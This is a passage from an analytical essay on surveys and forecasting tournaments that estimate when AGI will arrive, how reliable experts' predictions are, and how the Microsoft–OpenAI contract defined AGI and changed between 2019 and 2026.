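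Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", but he considers superintelligence a very serious threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine.

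Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the two surveys are consistent. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given an even chance of HLMI by 2050, some 37 years ahead, with superintelligence to come later still. People with those views would naturally tick "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Its format also hid how likely respondents thought an earlier arrival was. A fellow who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably tick the same box as one who expected it in the year 3000.

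Etzioni did not ask whether superintelligence would be dangerous, but Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the highly cited authors who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. They add that people do not ignore climate change even though its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

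Dafoe and Russell interpret the poll more convincingly than Etzioni does. Etzioni did have more senior researchers, with 80 fellows compared with 29 highly cited authors, and a quarter of the fellows ruled out superintelligence altogether. But Dafoe and Russell go too far when they suggest that the headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, because a person can choose the most likely of four options without thinking it certain. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and welcomed the agreement that claims about risk need data. Both sides had asked eminent AI researchers, so they disagreed more about what the answers meant than about who the experts were.

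### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, uses a broader rule. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The 2022 edition covered authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 edition added three more conferences and a journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). This rule counts a doctoral student with one recent NeurIPS paper as an expert but excludes a pioneer who has stopped publishing. In 2023, authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the whole sample, so the choice of venue made little difference.

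Respondents' backgrounds made more difference. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. The same selection rule would therefore give a different date if the leading conferences drew their authors from different countries.

The wording of the question mattered far more. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of its question about human-level AI. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is the project's definition of HLMI and much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which the project calls "full automation of labor". AI Impacts tells both groups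 to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt.

| Edition | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

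Researchers expect machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people generations before they can take over every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile with what the two questions mean. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and deciding when to stop, so machines that could do every task could also take over surgery. The same reasoning applies to other jobs, so the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task.

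Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. It could be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. But the two versions also differ in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people who got the question about occupations estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may well have given a later date for all occupations.

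Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half the respondents saw a list of probabilities and estimated the number of years until each, while the other half saw a list of years and estimated the probability for each. Both groups used the same definition of HLMI, but in 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance of it in 17 years and the second group's implied 34. The combined forecast of 2047 merges these two sets of answers.

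Combining the answers requires further choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each set of three and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent, which is not the same as a date by which half of the respondents expect HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations from 2023 and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents the respondents' beliefs more fairly than a single date does.

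Changes from one edition to the next are more informative than the forecast dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording nearly constant. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for when it could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The forecast for tasks moved earlier even when counting only the half of the 2023 sample whose answer format produced later dates. Their answers implied a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

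### The edition published in September 2026

The fourth edition, which AI Impacts announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about one in ten), and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 as the year when there is an even chance that AI can do every task.

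The definition of an expert has also become outdated. According to Portfolio, the organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its names. An engineer who has spent three years training the most capable models but has published nothing about it does not count as an expert.

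Approaching company staff directly causes a different problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes the nonprofit Palisade Research's published interviews with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and most of those who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say.

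AI Impacts also worries about participation, since most people it invites do not answer. It pays respondents and says little in the invitation about the survey's contents, so that people with strong views about the future of AI are not the only ones to reply. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that the sample was not full of people for whom the future of AI is a cause. It also means that more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the main event whose date they were asked to predict.

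Critics also object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted for the 2023 edition. He argues that asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. His complaint, which resembles Dreyfus's, applies less strongly to the questions about dates, although those also ask people to imagine a machine they may consider impossible. Grace replies to criticisms in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods and says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

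### AAAI's panel and the forecasters' panel

AAAI returned to the question in March 2025 with a report by a panel on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked about AGI by name, but not when it would arrive. Some 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", meaning building larger systems with more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result does not show how far away they thought AGI was, because a researcher who expects one more invention to be enough, and expects it next year, could agree with the 76 per cent. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach, which changes whenever a company finds a new way to train its models.

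When the panel also asked about priorities, 77 per cent of respondents chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent chose pursuing AGI directly. This suggests that most of these researchers do not regard AGI as the goal of their own work. But the question was somewhat loaded, because few people would favour an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. The two aims are also compatible, since a company can pursue AGI and try to keep its risks acceptable.

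The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, draws its experts from several disciplines. Its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside members of the public. The institute also asks superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks for specific numerical forecasts and checks their accuracy over time.

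In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, using a demanding definition. AI would have to outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date for it was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

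The assumption makes 2050 look earlier than it is. It leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century, to which the median expert gave 20 per cent. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The result is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. On these figures, the panel's date for a 50% chance of AGI is some years after 2050. AI Impacts' date of 2042 for every task has no such condition, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

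The institute also avoids the question of who will certify AGI by having the panel decide by majority whether it exists. This is practical because the forecasters know how the question will be settled. It also means that the choice of panellists affects both the forecast and the decision. A panel with more economists might wait for labour-market evidence, while one with more computer scientists might accept test results.

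AGI looked nearer in another 2026 poll, which used a looser definition and surveyed different people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, covers a survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October. The survey accepted researchers who had written preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, as well as those with reviewed papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Of these researchers, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, about two-thirds in total. However, 52.4 per cent of the whole sample said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the definition alone could explain much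 of the difference from the institute's panel, because a system could do "a wide range" of tasks and still fail at some that "every occupation" would include.

### What a publication record qualifies someone to judge

A peer-reviewed paper at a leading conference is good evidence of what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. Its authors have made some part of machine learning work, or shown why it doesn't, and other specialists have checked the result. This makes the authors well placed to judge claims about their own area, such as whether a new method really learns from fewer examples or only appears to because its training data included the test.

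Grace and colleagues also asked a question close to this knowledge: how much of the distance to human-level performance had respondents' own area covered since they started working in it? If machine translation had gone a third of the way in ten years, for example, the rest would take another twenty years at the same speed. The median answer implied 19 years, close to the 24-year forecast for every task and far from the 93-year forecast for every occupation. This gives some support to the earlier date, but the calculation assumes steady progress, and human-level systems in separate areas would not add up to one general system.

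Questions about AGI require knowledge from many fields. Predicting when every occupation will be automated requires knowing what surgeons, electricians and salespeople do, how much machines for those jobs would cost, and how quickly companies will pay for the research. In its shorter-term questions, AI Impacts counts a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. A university researcher may not know what those laboratories can do. Müller and Bostrom's respondents seem to have seen some difference between expertise in technical AI work and expertise on the survey's questions. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated themselves 6.26 on average for the first and 5.85 for the second.

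Surveying more people does not add knowledge that none of them have. Grace and colleagues note that averaging many guesses can cancel out errors that point in different directions. Averaging does not remove errors that researchers share because of the common influences Goldman warned about. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and mention that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

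That is a reasonable case for including them, but it doesn't justify surveying only them. The Forecasting Research Institute can put a labour economist on its panel, whereas AI Impacts would invite her only if she had published at an AI conference.

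## How well the chosen experts have forecast

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so outsiders can judge forecasters by their track record, the test Goldman favoured. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two other researchers had searched the literature on their behalf and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some idea of when a machine would match human cognitive abilities.

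### Ninety-five predictions

Many of the predictors had not given a specific year, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single date. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, and if someone gave a year with even odds, he took that year. If someone predicted superintelligence, or something slightly short of human level, and gave no other date, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide what people meant by phrases such as "within thirty years". In a prediction made in 2000, that phrase gives 2015 if it describes a range and 2030 if it describes a deadline. The data include Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he admits that he counted it as a non-expert's prediction and no longer stood by it.

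The experts' dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but late enough that nobody will hold him to it. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the twenty-year pattern. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). They found no support for the Maes-Garreau law, a theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

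Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and that both looked like 15 older predictions that had already failed. They concluded that AI experts seemed to have no special ability to predict dates.

### A misread column

That conclusion rested partly on a mistake, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts identified four years later in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016). The published data did not show who was an expert. One column had 62 entries marked "expert authority", but it recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. An AI researcher who trusted his intuition would get the mark, as would a journalist who relied on what researchers had told him, but a researcher who gave an argument or a model would not. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had made several predictions and appeared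 on both sides of the comparison.

AI Impacts had sorted the predictors by occupation, and Armstrong used its groups to count the predictions again. Fifty-four per cent of the predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The numbers are small, but the groups no longer look alike. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the data with duplicates and survey averages removed, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered predictions publicly also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it, so readers who judge expert opinion by published predictions will think experts expect AI earlier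 than they do.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that short-range predictions come due sooner, so more of them have had time to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 a third of predictors say that AI is ten years away, a third say twenty and a third say thirty. By the end of 2010, three batches of ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. So if the failures look just like the full set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, people's forecasting habits have probably changed, and the old failures are weaker evidence about recent predictions than Armstrong and Sotala supposed.

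AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that the predicted waits were fairly similar. It points out that some reasonable beliefs stay the same as time passes, so this need not mean that forecasters failed to learn from events. For example, someone who thinks each year brings a 3 per cent chance of the decisive breakthrough will expect to wait about 23 years for an even chance of seeing it. If nothing happens for a decade and she still believes in the 3 per cent, she will say 23 years again. The joke that AI is always twenty years away is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence than it sounds.

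### When expert judgement is reliable

Sotala (2016) conceded the error but thought the overall conclusion still held, because the experts disagreed widely, many old predictions had proved false, and psychologists would expect this kind of expertise to be very hard to acquire.

The disagreement shows that most of the experts must be wrong, though one of them may still know something, and an outsider has no way to tell which. Psychology gives a stronger reason to doubt their forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts tend to be reliable when they do the same task repeatedly, can break the problem into parts, and find out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain will know by the next evening, whereas a researcher who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may have retired before anyone can check, and won't get to practise on a second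 case. Armstrong and Sotala thought that AI prediction clearly met only one of the conditions on their list, which is that people expect some errors.

They also distinguished between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that takes money and effort but no new ideas, and people can often estimate how long it will take. Video games need plenty of creative work, yet their announced release dates are seldom wildly wrong. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. Many AI predictions extrapolate the speed of computers until it matches some estimate for the brain. These predictions assume that the remaining work is grind, often without arguing for it.

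Experts can gain credibility by making interim predictions that others can check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute set out to collect such predictions, along with forecasts for the rest of the century.

### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants and 172 questions, mostly about threats to humanity. Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters, who had earned that title by forecasting short-term questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The other 80 were experts, whom the institute recruited by writing to university departments, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts chose among the applicants based on their publications and work history. Of the experts they accepted, 32 specialised in AI and the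 rest worked on pandemics, nuclear war, climate or long-run risk in general. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, which means many of the experts came from a community that already took these dangers seriously.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians:

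| By 2100, because of AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 3% | 0.38% |

Over four stages, participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, read other people's and revised their forecasts. They could win money for persuading others. Even so, few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

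Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest as an explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they run little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts has a more innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2050 has no reason to expect anything strange in 2024.

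The format may also have limited how many people changed their minds. In comments under the institute's announcement, former participants complained of hastily written notes, of waiting a week or more for a reply, and of teams made up of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One reader pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Still, the format allowed four months of paid argument, far more than most surveys offer.

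Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Participants who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters scored better than experts. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Both groups were about equally good at guessing the experts' answers, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at guessing other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may show only how well they know each other.

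### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of its tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. These rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the extrapolated trend.

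AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

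| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but how much better they did depends on whether we count the four outcomes separately. The outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved, and a forecaster who underestimated that would miss all four. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio in the experts' favour is nearer to the 2.5 we get from the averages. If they had been independent, we could have multiplied the probabilities in each column, giving the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly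 65.

The climate questions are another reason for caution. Experts had expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were more accurate only in AI. Four related outcomes are not enough to show whether the AI experts understood their subject better or simply shared specialists' optimism about their own fields in a period when AI happened to justify it.

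The record also doesn't show whose view of the distant future to trust. The institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The people who did best on questions about 2024 were about as worried about 2100 as those who did worst.

### Linking the near future to AGI

A short-term question is evidence about AGI only if the answer would change a reasonable person's forecast of AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 10 per cent chance. She decides that if a certain robot can run a stranger's kitchen by 2028, which she thinks 20 per cent likely, she will raise this to 30 per cent, and that otherwise she will lower it to 5 per cent. Her numbers are consistent, because

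0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The kitchen question is useful to her because her forecast would be very different depending on the answer. If she would forecast about 10 per cent either way, we would learn little about her view of AGI from her accuracy on the question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions for the debate about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, then used the interviews to produce 75 questions, arranged in simplified networks of events that affect one another. The method helps a sceptic and a worried expert agree in advance on what would change their minds, which the tournament's participants seldom managed.

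The institute's monthly expert panel also supplies some of the practice and feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. It had 339 experts when the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced it in November 2025. Some of its questions concern the near future, so panellists can learn from their mistakes. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the panel forecast progress on a benchmark by the research group METR that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. But panellists could become very good at predicting benchmark scores without finding out whether they can predict AGI well.

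### Why a vague forecast earns no record

A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 9 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the score is 0.09², or about 0.008, which is nearly perfect. If it has, the score is 0.91², or about 0.83, which is close to the worst possible. But if half the field says that AGI has arrived and half says that it hasn't, o has no agreed value, and the forecaster and his critics can each choose the one that suits them.

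The tournament got round this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave this a 1 per cent chance by 2030 and the median AI expert gave it 9 per cent, although only five AI experts answered. The institute will be able to score these forecasts, but the participants had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology's progress. Someone who predicted the technology perfectly could still score badly if Bostrom's standard for AGI was stricter or looser than she expected.

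Another question used a set of tests instead of a judge. A single system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing determined questioners that it was human), answer questions from many fields of expertise, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. The tournament's term for this was "advanced AI" rather than AGI. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI experts who answered.

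After the tournament, a follow-up survey took a third approach, defining AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that had transformed the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 per cent chance by 2070. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had given about a 21 per cent chance that Bostrom would say AGI had arrived by 2050. About 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom and 78 answered the follow-up, so some of the difference could come from who replied. The two forecasts also don't necessarily contradict each other, since Bostrom could say AGI had arrived while most people still had jobs.

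Most people who publicly predict AGI name neither a test for it nor a judge. Armstrong and Sotala thought Kurzweil's claim that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was clear enough to check. They contrast it with another researcher's forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, which takes careful reading to find out what would count. The median date in their data was 2030. Someone who predicted AGI for 2026 without defining it could cite the fifth of researchers in the Cybernews poll who thought it already existed, while a critic could cite the rest.

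## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake in the definition of AGI, because from 2019 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built it. Journalists called this arrangement the AGI clause. For years outsiders knew about it only from short public statements and leaks, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies has since made emails, testimony and the original contract public.

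### The 2019 partnership

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies would build a platform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that would "scale to AGI". OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It planned instead to keep any AGI for itself and license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" for Microsoft to sell, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

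The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's case. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". If both are read literally, a set of specialised programs that together did most paid work could meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's.

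According to OpenAI's website, as quoted in Fortune (2024), "the board determines when we've attained AGI", and such a system "is excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Willison describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights, but the quoted words are narrower. Microsoft would have kept its licence to earlier models and lost access to the AGI and, presumably, whatever came after it. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents in January 2026, likewise writes that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

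It was not clear that the board was well placed to make this decision, because it might have been late to hear about an AGI. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but accepted that he had probably not emailed it about the release.

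Microsoft had the most to lose if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. It had no seat on the board but did influence who sat on it. After the directors fired Altman in November 2023, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed possible new directors with him by text message. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Nothing in the published messages suggests he was thinking about the AGI clause.

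### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the two companies signed a new, unpublished agreement. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described the agreement's terms based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to the documents, those profits were about $100 billion.

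The maximum existed because the company OpenAI had created in 2019 was "capped-profit", meaning its investors could earn only up to a limit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote at the time that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining".

The report soon turned into the claim that the two companies had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. Slashdot's headline, *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, makes that claim, although the summary beneath it also mentions the test of surpassing humans at most economically valuable work. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats the profit as an additional condition, which fits the words "only when" better. A hugely profitable program that only placed advertisements would not have qualified, nor would a machine that could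 do most jobs but had no prospect of making $100 billion.

The systems also only had to be *able* to generate the profits, a test they could pass long before earning them. OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so requiring the profits to have been earned already would have put AGI many years away. Suppose OpenAI had finished a model in 2026 and projected that it would earn $10 billion a year for ten years. Whether the model passed would have depended on a business forecast, with assumptions about prices, running costs and competitors, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute it.

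The figure may not have been fixed either. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. California Insider reports that this target would rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four such increases, even without inflation, would bring it to

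$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion.

If the AGI threshold followed the investors' maximum, it would have risen too, and the same machine could have counted as AGI one year but not a few years later. No published document confirms that the two figures were linked. The memo partly supports The Information's report, since a maximum of $92 billion for Microsoft roughly fits a total of $100 billion.

### The expert panel

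The companies replaced these terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27 per cent. According to summaries published by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. GeekWire instead reported that the panel would make the declaration itself. Under the published terms, the panel could reject a premature declaration, but it had no stated power to act if OpenAI did not make one.

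The table sets out which rights depended on AGI under these terms, and what the companies announced about each of them six months later.

| Right or duty | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
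| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's IP are exclusive | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Only Azure offers OpenAI's models to other companies' software | Until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| Microsoft faces limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |

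Under the October announcement, the two exclusive rights lasted "until AGI". The announcement did not mention the panel in connection with these rights, though the panel would presumably have decided when that point was reached as well. Some terms did not depend on AGI. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

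The last row of the table shows how much the clause had already narrowed. In 2019 AGI was the only thing Microsoft could not have. By October 2025 Microsoft had a licence to any AGI that OpenAI built before 2033, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". The definition of research methods also excluded the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running them, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those whatever the panel decided. If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost income, exclusivity and access to OpenAI's unpublished research.

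The companies disclosed almost nothing about the panel except that it would be "independent" and "expert". They did not say who would sit on it, how many members it would have, who would appoint or pay them, or which fields they would come from. They also did not publish the criteria, the evidence OpenAI would have to submit, the majority required, a deadline, or any right of appeal. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* found a panel sensible, since AGI is a buzzword and a declaration could move financial markets, but asked who would choose the experts.

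It is unclear which definition the panel would have applied. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own relationship had not changed. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained "the same", but they did not give the definition. It is very unlikely to have been the one The Information described, at least in its original form, because that definition relied on a maximum profit and the October deal had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The companies may have agreed on a new figure or returned to the 2019 wording, but they did not tell the public.

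### The terms of April 2026

Two months after that assurance, the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical lists of terms on 27 April. Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies did not disclose the percentage or the cap, which press reports put at 20 per cent and $38 billion.

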